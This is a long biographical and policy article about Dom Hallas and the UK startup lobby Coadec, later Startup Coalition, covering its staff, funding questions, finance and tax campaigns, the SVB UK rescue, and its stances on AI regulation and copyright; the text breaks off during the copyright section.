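# Dom Hallas: career and policy work at Coadec and Startup Coalition

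## Hallas's career and the organisation he leads

Dom Hallas is the executive director of Startup Coalition, a British group that lobbies government on behalf of technology startups as a whole rather than individual paying clients. He has run it since early 2018. The organisation began in 2010 as the Coalition for a Digital Economy, or Coadec, and took its present name in June 2023.

He still held the post in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, then about to become prime minister, was considering breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Hallas and Julian David, chief executive of techUK, the trade association for the wider technology industry, wrote Burnham a joint letter. They argued that DSIT worked because it put researchers, AI practitioners and policymakers in one place, and that abolishing it would be "the wrong change at the wrong time". Government Technology's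 *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* and Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* both reported that line. Burnham went ahead with the break-up and moved science and innovation into an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* included Hallas, still titled executive director, among the critics.

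### Before Coadec

None of Hallas's published biographies lists where he studied. Most of the public information about his earlier jobs comes from the announcement of his appointment to Coadec, which Crowdfund Insider published. Coadec had good reason to present him favourably, but the job titles are specific enough to be useful.

Hallas's earliest listed role was account manager at Sovereign Strategy, a public policy consultancy, where he lobbied for clients on technology policy and financial regulation. Coadec spends much of its time on similar subjects.

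He later worked on the India Smart Cities Challenge as government liaison and communications director. Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charitable organisation, ran the Challenge as part of a flagship programme of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. The programme was to distribute $7.5 billion for technology-led improvements in Indian cities.

He then moved to the Department for Exiting the European Union (DExEU), which Theresa May's government set up in 2016 to handle Brexit. Coadec emphasised this job most when it hired him, but it is also the least documented. Crowdfund Insider gave no title or policy brief for it, and FounderHub's *Get to know*, a profile of the organisation and its staff on a website for founders, describes him only as a civil servant there. It is therefore unclear how much of his Brexit work involved technology companies.

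Hallas came to Coadec as a policy professional who had worked for a consultancy, a philanthropy and a ministry. None of those jobs was at a startup, but Coadec already had founders who could speak from experience.

Hallas was due to succeed Romilly Dennys at Coadec in January 2018. The announcement gives only the month, but the year can be worked out from Dennys's departure. She left in October to become special adviser, a minister's personal political appointee, to Karen Bradley, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Bradley ran that department from July 2016 to January 2018, and "Digital" was added to its name only in the summer of 2017, so Dennys must have left in October 2017. The government announcement *Powerful new forum to boost jobs and growth in UK digital economy* already uses the longer name in connection with a meeting on Monday 3 July, a date that fits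 2017. By the time Jeremy Wright took over the department in July 2018, Hallas was speaking for Coadec as executive director in FF News' *Coadec, the policy voice of Britain's tech startups, launches '12 Principles*.

### What Coadec was for

Jeff Lynn, one of Coadec's founders, also co-founded Seedrs, a platform where the public buys shares in young companies. Lynn recalled in *Start-ups are at the heart of our growth story* that tech startups in 2010 were "a curious oddity", clustered in a few parts of East London, and that the idea of a "Silicon Roundabout" at Old Street was an inside joke. The founders wanted a voice in policy because they expected decisions made without them to go against them. The journalist Mike Butcher, then editor of TechCrunch Europe, was the other prominent figure at the start, and The Register's *Why DOES Google lobby so much?* (2012) called him the founder.

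Lynn had moved from chief executive to chairman by the time he hired Hallas. British startups recruited heavily from abroad and raised money from foreign investors, and Brexit put both at risk. It also reopened the question of which rules British companies would have to follow. Crowdfund Insider reported that Coadec would now campaign on access to global talent, investment and regulation. The first qualification Lynn cited for Hallas was his time at DExEU. Hallas said Brexit had reminded everyone how much public policy mattered to the success of technology companies.

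Dennys had followed a similar route. According to Women Who Tech's *Romilly Dennys*, she had been a special adviser to the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions and a political consultant before Coadec, and her new job with Bradley focused on technology and digital policy. Coadec lobbied Bradley's department more than any other, and its next head came straight from another ministry. Such moves are common in British lobbying. They give a small organisation people who know how decisions are made and who to call. Critics of lobbying object to this advantage because companies without such contacts have to wait their turn.

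### Network, staff and board

Startup Coalition says its network includes more than 4,000 startups. The organisation does not explain in the FounderHub profile what a company must do to count as part of the network, whether it pays, or whether it has any say in the positions that Hallas and his staff take. The figure is best read as the number of companies the organisation can contact, consult or invite to sign a letter, not the number that have endorsed a given policy.

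The staff is small. Besides Hallas, the FounderHub profile covers seven people, and it is undated, so some may have moved on since.

| Person | Post | Policy areas or duties | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinous Ali | Deputy executive director | No separate portfolio given | Public First (a policy consultancy); techUK |
| Charlie Mercer | Policy director | Financial technology, investment, tax, smart data, climate technology | American Express |
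| Kir Nuthi | Head of tech regulation | AI and data, copyright, cybersecurity, robotics, quantum computing | Center for Data Innovation; NetChoice |
| Marcus Foster | Head of policy campaigns | Cryptocurrency, gig and sharing economy, transport, space and property technology | Liberal Democrat election campaigns |
| Leah Friedlander | Head of engagement | Relations with ministers, MPs and officials; events | US Senate; a 2020 US presidential campaign |
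| Luke Kosky | Fintech policy lead | Open banking, payments, consumer credit, licensing | Royal Mail |
| Bella Rhodes | Talent policy lead | Immigration, skills, employment, share options for staff | Fragomen (immigration services) |

Most of these people come from politics, trade bodies and corporate policy teams, as Hallas does. Nuthi's past work at NetChoice, an American trade association whose members include several of the largest internet companies, is relevant to the organisation's independence. The portfolios are also broad. One person covers AI, copyright, cybersecurity and quantum computing, each of which would occupy a team at a large company or a ministry.

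Startup Coalition described itself as "a small operation" in *Head of GovTech and Procurement*, a job advert from early 2026. The post, based at its Shoreditch office, was to head Pipeline, a new programme meant to help startups sell to the public sector. The successful candidate would work directly with Hallas, hold events where startups demonstrate their products to government buyers, help procurement teams simplify tender documents that put small companies off, and lead the organisation's lobbying on procurement. Pipeline takes Startup Coalition some way beyond its old role, because the organisation will be introducing suppliers to the same government it lobbies to change its buying rules.

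A steering board advises Hallas. Within months of his arrival, Coadec added seven people to it, with Lynn as chair. FF News's list of the new members leans towards politics and policy. They were Syed Kamall, who then led the European Conservatives and Reformists group in the European Parliament; Victoria Nash, deputy director of the Oxford Internet Institute; Flora Coleman, who ran public policy at the money-transfer company TransferWise; Constantin Cotzias, chairman of Bloomberg in London; Euan Blair of the training company WhiteHat; Nitika Agarwal of Apolitical; and Daniel Korski, founder of Public, which works with startups selling to government.

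The board members Coadec added in 2023 come mostly from companies and investors. City AM's *Coadec follows Silicon Valley Bank UK and goes for a new look* lists Carlos Espinal, managing partner of the investment firm Seedcamp; Dev Amratia and Alex Depledge, the founders of the startups nPlan and Resi; Tom Shinner, chief operating officer of Entrepreneur First, which backs people before they have founded a company; and Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe, who researches entrepreneurship and private equity at the London School of Economics. The later board is closer to the companies Coadec represents, though investors have interests of their own, particularly on tax relief.

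### Funding and independence

The funding for this work is harder to establish. Startup Coalition calls itself independent in both the FounderHub profile and the job advert, and names no funder in either.

The main public challenge to that description dates from July 2012, when The Register accused Google of astroturfing British politics, which means organising campaigns that pass for spontaneous public opinion, and used Coadec as an example. It reported that Coadec had started with Google's help and that its first offensive was a report on copyright sponsored by Google. A mentoring day for startups, also sponsored by Google, prompted the article. It took place at Campus, a London office complex that Google ran, and included a Coadec session on the policies that startups from outside the UK should tell Parliament to change.

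The most substantial part of the charge concerns Coadec's 2011 copyright report. Coadec surveyed small and medium-sized digital companies for the report and found that 66 per cent thought UK copyright fair and 10 per cent did not, while 72 per cent disagreed that the copyright regime stopped them innovating and 7 per cent agreed. The report then devoted pages to the views of investors and startups, several of them anonymous, who wanted the law changed. The Register's interpretation was that Coadec had asked startups for their opinion, received an answer that did not suit its sponsor, and argued the sponsor's case anyway.

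The Register wrote as an opponent, with a good deal of mockery, but the percentages are Coadec's own and they are awkward for it. In Coadec's defence, a survey of existing companies cannot include those that copyright law discouraged from starting, and a lobby for new companies might reasonably care about them. Still, an organisation that claims to speak for startups needs a good explanation for departing so far from what most of them told it.

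Butcher declined to tell The Register how much Google had contributed, and said Coadec did not pay him. Lynn, who had not been at the Campus event, described it as "more a set of brainstorming discussion sessions than actual policy formulation", which may well be fair, but he did not address Google's funding either.

All of this happened more than five years before Hallas arrived, and it is no evidence that Google funds Startup Coalition now, but it does suggest where any problem would show up. Startups and very large technology companies often want the same thing, such as looser copyright rules, and on those subjects it is hard to tell from a startup lobby's position who influences it. They can be opponents on competition law, because a startup may depend on a large company's app store or search results while trying to take its customers. Startup Coalition's positions on such questions are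 a better test of its independence than a profile that calls it independent, and a published list of funders would be better still.

### The change of name

Coadec became Startup Coalition on the evening of 12 June 2023, when Hallas and Lynn announced the new name at an event with Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister. FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023) reported the change the next day. The organisation had lobbied for a rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm when it collapsed that March, so press coverage of the collapse uses the old name.

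Lynn said the old name was out of date. When he helped found the group, the "digital economy" was seen as a separate and slightly comic part of business, but by 2023 virtually every sector was adopting digital technology, and startups were supplying it. Hallas told City AM that British technology's success meant it now faced "new challenges". The name change coincided with the arrival of the new board members and Nuthi, whom the organisation hired mainly to work on AI regulation.

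It also published a ranking of the 50 parliamentary constituencies with the most startups. Hallas concluded that the startup economy was increasingly in every part of the country. The figures only partly support this, because eight of the top ten constituencies were in London. The other two were Manchester Central, with 252 tech startups, and Cambridge, with 245. Lynn, writing about the same data, drew a gloomier conclusion about the shortage of capital outside London and the South East.

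### Public standing and advisory seats

Journalists often seek comment from Hallas, as they did over DSIT, and he speaks regularly at conferences. London Tech Week and SXSW London both listed him as a speaker in 2026, each on a page titled *Dom Hallas*. The London Tech Week biography includes a place on Politico's 2023 list of "20 People who matter in UK tech". His FounderHub profile lists him as 13th on a "Top 40 Lobbying Power List" for the UK but gives no year or publisher. He was also on the longlist for Computer Weekly's 2023 UKtech50 ranking of influential people in British technology, although a longlist is a much weaker distinction. These rankings show that people who follow the industry know who he is, but they are poor evidence of whether he changed any particular policy.

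The London Tech Week biography also lists three advisory seats as current. There is evidence that he held each of them at some point, but it isn't clear that he still holds any of them.

The first is on the Digital Economy Council, a committee of outside members that advised ministers. Coadec, like Google, Facebook and Apple, belonged to it from its first meeting in 2017, before Hallas joined. According to the minutes (Digital Economy Council, 2022), he attended an hour-long online meeting chaired by Nadine Dorries on 2 February 2022. The government's membership page, *Digital Economy Council*, also lists him, but it still names Michelle Donelan as chair and Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, a job she left in February 2023. In October 2023 the minister Paul Scully (2023) said in a written parliamentary answer, *Digital Economy Council*, that the Council had last met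 on 18 January 2023. He credited it with important help in the sale of Silicon Valley Bank UK in March 2023, which must have been given outside formal meetings. There is little sign that the Council still exists in any form, and DSIT, the department Scully was answering for, has since gone.

Hallas's seat on the trade advisory group has lapsed. In July 2020 the government created eleven such groups, including one for telecoms and technology, to give its negotiators industry's view during trade talks with Japan, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In Computer Weekly's *Tech and telecoms advisory group set up to help trade negotiations*, Hallas welcomed the idea because the wording of an agreement can matter a great deal to a startup. Nick Dearden, director of the campaign group Global Justice Now, told the same publication that the technology group looked like "a corporate dream".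 He said it had no trade unions, charities or academics, possibly because they would not sign confidentiality agreements. The September 2022 membership list, *Trade advisory groups*, supports his description of the membership. Hallas represents Coadec among the 22 members, alongside Google, IBM, Samsung and Salesforce, and only a handful of the others came from small companies or their investors. The government has since withdrawn the list and replaced the whole system of groups.

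Hallas has also been on the board of Allied for Startups, an international association of startup lobbies. Startup Coalition still belongs to the association, but by June 2026 the *Our team* page of Allied for Startups listed Hallas's deputy, Vinous Ali, as its representative and no longer listed Hallas.

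## Campaigns on startup finance and skilled migration

The London Tech Week biography of Hallas lists four "recent successes" for Startup Coalition: the "design and establishment" of the Future Fund, new visas for technology workers, higher limits on the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme (SEIS), and the "bailout" of SVB UK. All four happened, though the last was not quite a bailout. It is less clear how much Hallas and his staff contributed, because many other people also spoke for startups and ministers had their own reasons to act. A public request from Coadec before a decision is useful evidence of influence, but an outsider's account connecting the request to the decision is better evidence.

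### The Future Fund

Many startups could not use the government's first Covid schemes because they had no profits, and some had no sales. A young technology company may spend investors' money for years while it builds a product, which makes it look like a bad borrower to a bank even if its investors are content.

Hallas responded with a campaign called Save Our Startups. According to a podcast listing on Fountain, it was a Coadec project that sought new grants for venture-backed companies that did not fit the existing schemes. Kingsley Napley's *Has the S.O.S from startups been answered?* (2020) reported that prominent entrepreneurs and other industry bodies also backed the campaign, and that a petition attracted 6,000 signatures.

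Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced the Future Fund on 20 April 2020. The government would lend a company between £125,000 and £5 million if private investors put in at least as much. Cadwalader's *COVID-19 Update* (2020) gave the initial budget as £250 million. Applications opened on 20 May. The matching rule had no exceptions, according to Edwin Coe's *Future Fund Business Loan Scheme* (2020), and a company also had to have raised at least £250,000 from private investors in the previous five years. The loans ran for up to three years at an interest rate of at least 8 per cent. They converted into shares at the company's next large funding round, at a price at least 20 per cent below what new investors paid.

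Suppose a company borrows £500,000 from the Future Fund and £500,000 from private investors on the same terms. A year later it raises £2 million from new investors at £10 a share. The loans convert into shares at a 20 per cent discount, or £8 each, so the government gets 62,500 shares instead of 50,000. These are worth £625,000 at the new investors' price, a paper gain of £125,000 before interest. The private lenders get the same. If the company began with 400,000 shares, it now has 725,000, after issuing 200,000 to the new investors and 125,000 to the lenders. The government owns about 8.6 per cent. The founders bear part of the cost of the discount because it reduces their percentage. If the company later fails, the government's shares are worth nothing.

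The fund closed to applications at the end of January 2021. It lent about £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies, more than four times the initial budget.

The main early criticism of the Future Fund was that it suited companies backed by venture capital firms and left out many others. Many angel investors, individuals who back young companies, use the Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS), which gives them income tax relief when they buy shares. According to the analysis *Announcement of the Future Fund* (2020), matching money from investors who wanted that relief did not appear to qualify, and companies that had grown without outside investors could not apply at all.

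The argument for not giving EIS relief on the new loans is that the relief rewards people for taking the full risk of owning shares, and a loan with interest and a discount is safer. Parliament protected the relief that investors had already claimed on older shares, but did not extend it to the loans. The matching rule was practical because officials could not assess thousands of young companies in a few weeks, so they relied on private investors to choose. The need for speed is a reasonable justification, but it does not help sound companies that happened to have the wrong kind of investor.

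Coadec can reasonably claim to have helped bring about the fund, because it campaigned publicly for special treatment of venture-backed companies and the government provided it within weeks. It has a weaker claim to have designed the fund. According to Orrick's *COVID-19 UK* (2020), four law firms worked with the Treasury to devise it after calls from the technology industry, including investors and venture capital firms. Cooley (2020) named them as Goodwin, Cooley, Taylor Wessing and Orrick. Save Our Startups had also asked for grants, but companies received loans that could dilute their founders' stakes.

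### SEIS limits

SEIS is for companies at an earlier stage than most that the Future Fund helped. Someone who buys new shares in a very young company can take half the price off their income tax bill, so £10,000 of shares costs £5,000 after relief. The government caps how much each company can raise this way. The cap had been £150,000 since the scheme began in 2012, and after ten years of rising wages that amount paid for much less work.

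Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced an increase to £250,000 in his September 2022 mini-budget, and it took effect in April 2023. He also doubled the amount on which one investor could claim relief each year, from £100,000 to £200,000. Companies could now raise the money up to three years into trading instead of two, and with gross assets of up to £350,000 instead of £200,000. Jeremy Hunt, who replaced Kwarteng, cancelled most of the mini-budget but kept these changes.

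The biography gives no detail of Coadec's part in this, but the organisation has kept working on the subject. A Chinese report-sharing site carries its submission to the Treasury before the autumn 2025 Budget as Startup Coalition's *我们提交的2025年秋季预算* (2025). Several of the 26 recommendations concern SEIS. Hallas and his staff wanted a cap above £250,000, mainly for companies built on new science or engineering, which cost more to start. They also wanted regulated financial technology companies to qualify, and investors to be able to pay up to 24 months before receiving their shares. They asked for the tax authority, HMRC, to say in advance whether a company was likely to qualify, even if it had not yet found an investor.

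These requests come from people who know the scheme well, which makes it plausible that they played a role in the earlier increase. But the requests came more than two years after that increase.

### Visas for technology workers

Until the end of 2020, a London startup could hire a programmer from Warsaw almost as easily as one from Leeds. After free movement ended, it generally needed a Home Office licence to sponsor that programmer's visa. The fees and paperwork are a much heavier burden for a company of ten people than for a bank.

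The biography refers only to "new technology-focused visas". Four routes that opened while Hallas ran the organisation partly fit that description, although none is exclusively for technology.

| Route | Opened | Main conditions at opening |
|---|---|---|
| Global Talent | February 2020 | No job offer needed; an approved body endorses the applicant as a leader or likely future leader in their field |
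| High Potential Individual | May 2022 | No job offer needed; a degree from a listed university outside the UK in the past five years |
| Scale-up | August 2022 | A job offer from a company whose staff or turnover has grown by an average of 20 per cent a year for three years, with at least ten staff at the start |
| Innovator Founder | April 2023 | An endorsed plan for a business that is new, viable and able to grow; no fixed minimum investment |

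The Scale-up visa is probably the most useful to companies competing for staff, because workers can leave the sponsoring employer after six months without finding another sponsor. The growth test limits its value, since a company in its first or second year has no three-year record.

The claim about visas is the hardest of the biography's four to assess, because it doesn't specify which visas or what Coadec did to secure them. Access to foreign talent was already listed as a campaign subject when Coadec hired Hallas. In the 2025 submission, he and his staff asked the government to support Tech Nation, an organisation that helps technology companies grow, in attracting people other than researchers through the Global Talent Fund.

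They also asked for a three-month legal limit on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining or starting a rival. Young (2026) reports in *Healey unveils 10 per cent Founders Relief and halves BADR limit* that a year later the chancellor, John Healey, promised to reform skilled worker visas and non-compete clauses so that people could move more easily from one successful company to the next. The promise suits Startup Coalition, but a Conservative government had already proposed the same three-month limit in 2023.

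### The SVB UK weekend

Hallas's part in the rescue of SVB UK is much easier to trace, because reporters quoted him at the time. SVB UK was a separate British company with its own balance sheet, but the collapse of its American parent on Friday 10 March 2023 set off a run on it too. It applied for £1.8 billion of liquidity that day, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. Late that evening the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency unless meaningful new information emerged. SVB UK would stop making payments and accepting deposits in the meantime.

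In a bank insolvency, the deposit guarantee scheme pays each eligible depositor up to £85,000, with a target of seven days. Depositors must wait for anything above that while liquidators sell the bank's assets. The limit covers most households, but a startup with £2 million in the bank and a monthly wage bill of £150,000 could not cover one month's wages with it. Hephzi Pemberton, founder of the data consultancy Equality Group, told the Financial Times that 90 per cent of the company's funds were stuck in SVB UK and that it was scrambling to pay its March wages. Startups would normally turn to their investors for help, but Shaw (2023) pointed out in *Inside ‘Operation Yeti’* that some of those investors also banked with SVB UK.

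British startups depended heavily on SVB UK. Shaw, the founder of the network Tech London Advocates, said that, on early estimates, up to 40 per cent of them had an account or other relationship there. The Bank of England's statement that SVB UK had "a limited presence in the UK and no critical functions supporting the financial system" fairly described its importance to other banks, but did not reflect this dependence.

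On Saturday Hallas said in a statement that Coadec had been talking to the Treasury and No 10, the prime minister's office, and that officials had worked overnight on policy options. Ng (2023) reported in *Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank UK* that Hallas then attended a Treasury roundtable with other technology representatives. In a second statement that evening, he said the immediate concerns were cash for companies and working bank accounts on Monday, and urged startups to stay in touch with the Treasury.

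About 210 startup founders and leaders sent Hunt an open letter the same day. They said they employed more than 10,000 people and had raised £3.5 billion, and they accused the Bank of England of "a dangerous lack of understanding" of their sector. Hallas told the Financial Times that the government needed a plan by Monday.

UKTN's *Government in Silicon Valley Bank crisis talks to save UK startups* reported that the prime minister, the chancellor and the governor of the Bank of England held emergency talks over the weekend. On Sunday the venture capital association, then called the BVCA, said it had worked overnight with its members to collect data on the damage. In UK Private Capital's *Updated statement responding to developments following the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), its director general, Michael Moore, warned that help was "needed by tomorrow". Negotiations with HSBC ran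 into the early hours, and HSBC bought SVB UK for £1 before the market opened on Monday 13 March. Customers regained access to all their money.

"Bailout" is a poor word for this, because it normally means that the state puts in public money. Here a private bank, HSBC, took on the business, and the American parent lost its subsidiary for a nominal sum. However, the Bank of England used its legal powers to transfer the shares, and the Treasury relaxed some banking rules so that HSBC could fund its new subsidiary.

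Some in the industry opposed government aid, arguing that it would create moral hazard, where people take more risk because they expect someone else to cover the loss. The sale spared taxpayers the cost, but the objection still partly applied because companies that had kept millions in one bank lost nothing.

Coadec shares the credit with several other groups. Shaw named it alongside the BVCA, Tech Nation, the Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology, and his own Tech London Advocates. He said members of a WhatsApp group called Save U.K. Tech gathered information from companies and pressed the government for a buyout. Shaw was not a neutral source, but his account fits what Hallas and Moore said at the time. Moore's members could see the finances of many companies at once, while Hallas had direct contact with founders and a place at the Treasury meeting.

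Their information probably helped change the official view. On Friday night the Bank of England saw little wider danger, but by the end of the weekend the Treasury was calling the matter a "high priority". This change would not have saved the deposits without a buyer.

### Taxes on founders and investors

Since 2024 much of Hallas's work has been on the tax founders pay when they sell their companies. Rachel Reeves, Labour's first chancellor after the 2024 election, made several reliefs less generous in her first Budget, including Business Asset Disposal Relief (BADR), which gives owners a lower rate of capital gains tax on a sale. That rate had been 10 per cent. According to the British Business Excellence Awards, it went up by four percentage points in April 2025 and by another four in April 2026, which brought it to 18 per cent. In the letter that opens the 2025 submission, Hallas told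 Reeves that her first Budget had badly damaged relations with founders and that more of them were asking whether to stay in Britain.

That autumn, newspapers reported that Reeves was considering a 20 per cent exit tax on British assets held by entrepreneurs who moved abroad. If such a tax applied to unrealised gains, a founder whose shares had risen by £10 million would owe £2 million on leaving, even without having sold anything. Supporters argue that a country should be able to tax gains people made while living there, and several countries do.

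Startup Coalition published a letter against the idea of an exit tax from more than 150 entrepreneurs and investors, who warned that introducing one would amount to telling founders to "get out early or not come at all". Nicol-Schwarz (2025) reported in *UK tech leaders urge Rachel Reeves to rule out exit tax* that Hallas called the idea "sheer economic masochism".

The Budget on 26 November 2025 contained no exit tax and met several of the requests in Startup Coalition's submission, some almost exactly. The Enterprise Management Incentives scheme (EMI) in the table lets growing companies give staff share options on favourable tax terms. Venture capital trusts (VCTs) are listed funds that invest in young companies, and their investors receive tax relief.

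| Startup Coalition's request | Result in the November 2025 Budget |
|---|---|
| EMI for companies with assets of up to £150 million and 500 employees | £120 million and 500 employees |
| EMI options that last 15 years instead of 10 | 15 years |
| VCT investment of £20–30 million per company | A lifetime limit of £24 million, or £40 million for research-heavy companies |
| A review of how tax could encourage entrepreneurship | A call for evidence |
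| No stamp duty on share transactions | A three-year exemption for companies that list in the UK |
| An SEIS cap above £250,000 | No change |

Hallas called the package "emphatically" founder-friendly, according to City AM's *British founders dodged an exit tax*. That description was generous. Companies could now raise more money from venture capital trusts, but Reeves also cut the income tax relief for people who invest in the trusts from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, which gave them less reason to invest.

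The match on EMI is the best evidence of influence in any of these campaigns, but other people were asking for similar things. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s startup adviser quits ahead of Budget over 'sideshow' treatment of entrepreneurs*, gave part of the credit for the EMI expansion to Alex Depledge, whom Reeves had appointed as the Treasury's entrepreneurship adviser in June 2025. Depledge had joined the board of Hallas's organisation in 2023, so some of the influence that looks like hers may be his, and vice versa.

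Tech Nation said in *Autumn Budget Founders Pulse* that it and Startup Coalition had raised founders' objections to the exit tax with the government. Reeves had never announced the tax, so it is hard to know how close she came to introducing it.

Healey replaced Reeves in July 2026, and Depledge said she had to win the same arguments again with him. Days before his first Budget, Depledge announced that she was leaving and complained that ministers treated fast-growing companies as "a bit of a sideshow".

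The Budget on 28 October nevertheless contained a large tax cut for some founders. From April 2027, Founders' Relief is due to reduce capital gains tax to 10 per cent on up to £10 million of lifetime gains. Healey partly funded this by halving the lifetime limit on BADR to £500,000. He also announced a new share option scheme, EMI 2. Startup Coalition had asked for an "EMI+" scheme for companies too large for the existing EMI scheme.

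The 26 recommendations in 2025 included the review of entrepreneurship and tax but not Founders' Relief. HM Treasury had said it would consider responses to its call for evidence when developing further reforms. Startup Coalition's request may therefore have helped start the process that led to the relief, even if Hallas did not propose it in this form.

The form of founders' relief has proved unpopular. A founder must have owned at least 25 per cent of the company when it began trading and must meet a five-year ownership requirement. The company must also pass two of three tests, on revenue growth, staff growth and £1.5 million of research spending. The Treasury expects about 600 people a year to qualify (Koopman, 2026, *'Bonkers' founders' relief criticised over rules that could punish startup growth*). HMRC estimates about 400 companies a year (Jones, 2026, *Founders Relief for just 400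 firms as adviser quits over 'sideshow'*).

Helen Miller, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, called the relief "bonkers" because it would encourage founders to make decisions that harmed productivity. A company just short of the staffing test, for instance, might hire people it did not need. The entrepreneur Tim Creswick pointed out that five equal co-founders would own 20 per cent each and all fail the ownership test. He also questioned a test based on staff numbers when AI lets companies grow with fewer people.

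Tech Nation's members were more positive. WebWire's *Founders Back EMI2 but Want More Support to Scale* (2026) reported that the group had consulted about 100 founders and startup leaders, who liked EMI 2 and the intention behind Founders' Relief but wanted changes to its design. By then Healey had told MPs that he was reviewing the details, and Investment Week's *Healey to ‘fine tune’ Founders’ Relief by month-end* (2026) reported that adjustments were expected by the end of November.

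## Positions on technology regulation and AI

In the finance campaigns, Hallas mostly asked the government to help startups, while on regulation he has more often asked it to avoid harming them by accident.

### The Digital Charter

Coadec published its "12 Principles for the Digital Charter" in July 2018, about six months after Hallas arrived. Theresa May's government had launched the Charter that January as a programme to agree rules and norms for the online world. Ministers used it to work out what duties online companies should have, and some of that work led to the Online Safety Act 2023.

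Coadec asked ministers to consider startups in platform regulation, internet safety and data flows, according to FF News. Hallas hoped the principles would be a "roadmap" for Jeremy Wright, the new Secretary of State. He also warned of a coming "techlash", a backlash against technology companies.

Public anger at the time was mostly about a few very large companies, but a law written with Facebook in mind can apply to every site that hosts users' posts. Suppose such a law requires someone to be available at all hours to handle complaints. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five full-time staff once holidays are included. Facebook could easily absorb that cost, but a startup with ten employees would have to increase its staff by half.

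Brexit raised a similar problem for data flows. Unless the EU recognised British data protection law as adequate, companies would need special contract terms to receive personal data from the EU. Startups would generally have to hire lawyers to write these terms, while multinationals already have lawyers on staff.

### What Hallas has said about AI

Hallas has said fairly little about AI regulation under his own name. An early joint statement is *AI初创公司希望从监管中获得什么?* ("What do AI startups want from regulation?"), a July 2022 Coadec report that survives on a Chinese report-sharing site. De Coverley Veale, Hallas and Friedlander (2022) called startups the "litmus test" for AI rules and argued that the whole AI sector would suffer if the rules did not work for startups. They had polled startups on the main proposals in the EU's draft AI Act and found "deep reservations" about every one, which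 they considered a real opportunity for Britain after Brexit.

The poll is useful evidence of what founders disliked, but weaker evidence that the proposals were bad. Companies rarely welcome new duties, and Coadec did not poll the people those duties would protect.

In October 2023, shortly before Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hallas called the government's safety work, and the summit in particular, "vital". He added that Britain should "not just have the safest AI ecosystem but the best one too". His comments appeared in *Fix funding routes, reform visas and buy more chips*, the Tony Blair Institute's announcement of *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap*. Startup Coalition wrote the roadmap with the institute and the think tank Onward after hearing from more than 50 founders. Its 13 recommendations included widening the High Potential Individual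 visa and increasing government purchases of the chips that AI companies use.

Kir Nuthi, his head of tech regulation, said more bluntly in the same announcement that unless the government fixed the fundamentals alongside its safety work, "we don't stand a chance" of helping British AI businesses.

In these statements, Hallas came closest to expressing a view on catastrophic risk when he praised the summit, which dealt with severe risks from the most advanced models. He did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was or how the law should address the risk.

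Some investors were less happy with the summit because it left startups out. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that decisions might be made without people working at the front line. Matt Clifford, who co-organised the summit for the government, had already defended the restricted guest list on X, writing that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny and that those with a narrower focus "should be free to innovate".

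After Labour won the 2024 election, it promised in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation, to seek requirements for companies developing the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, then told companies that a bill would make their voluntary agreements with the government legally binding, according to UKTN's *Getting AI legislation right for startups must start with a shared definition*. The bill would also make the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, an arm's-length body. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the social effects of AI, urged ministers to introduce the bill as soon as practicable because people and public services were already using these systems.

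Hallas does not appear to have commented publicly on that plan. None of his statements here mentions open models, which anyone can download and modify, either. Others have made the startup case for them. Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reported that Tina Stowell, then chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said in a debate that legislation must not restrict open-source development or shut out smaller companies. It would be a guess to attribute that view to Hallas.

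The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no separate AI bill, although one had been promised, as Joe Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. That day, Hallas introduced and signed *The King's Speech*, Startup Coalition's guide to the 37 bills and draft bills it had counted. The guide did not comment on the absence of an AI bill.

It did welcome the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would speed up sandboxes for AI and defence. A sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. According to Bacudo (2026), in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, the bill would also let departments revise or repeal rules they considered outdated. The guide is written as "we" throughout and includes a promise to "always lean on the side of radical growth". Hallas put his name to it,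 so he presumably agrees, but it is the organisation's position.

Startup Coalition had asked for AI sandboxes in its AI Index that January. According to MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026), the Index found Britain better than anywhere else in Europe for building AI companies but far behind the United States. Computer Weekly's *UK's AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive* reports that Coreweave, which rents out computing power for AI, sponsored the Index.

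### What copyright law allows

Startup Coalition has argued its case on copyright in more detail than on any other AI issue, and Vinous Ali, Hallas's deputy, has presented that case to Parliament. The dispute is over text and data mining (TDM), which is copying large amounts of material so that a computer can analyse it, as developers do when they train AI models.

Since 2014, British law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (TDM), but only for non-commercial research. A doctoral student can mine 100,000 journal articles to which the university subscribes. If the student then founds a company and copies the same articles to train a product, the company generally needs permission.

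From December 2024 to February 2025, the government consulted on changing this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the four options.

| Option | Change to the law | Effect on a company training a model in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Needs permission unless an existing exception applies |
| 1 | Stronger copyright | Needs a licence in all cases |
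| 2 | A broad exception for data mining | Needs no permission, and rights holders cannot opt out |
| 3 | An exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | Needs permission only if the rights holder has opted out, and must disclose more about its training material |

The government at first preferred option 3, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Many of the responses came from the creative industries and used template letters, so the total is better evidence of how well that side organised than of public opinion. But some AI developers and researchers also disliked option 3, because other countries had looser rules.

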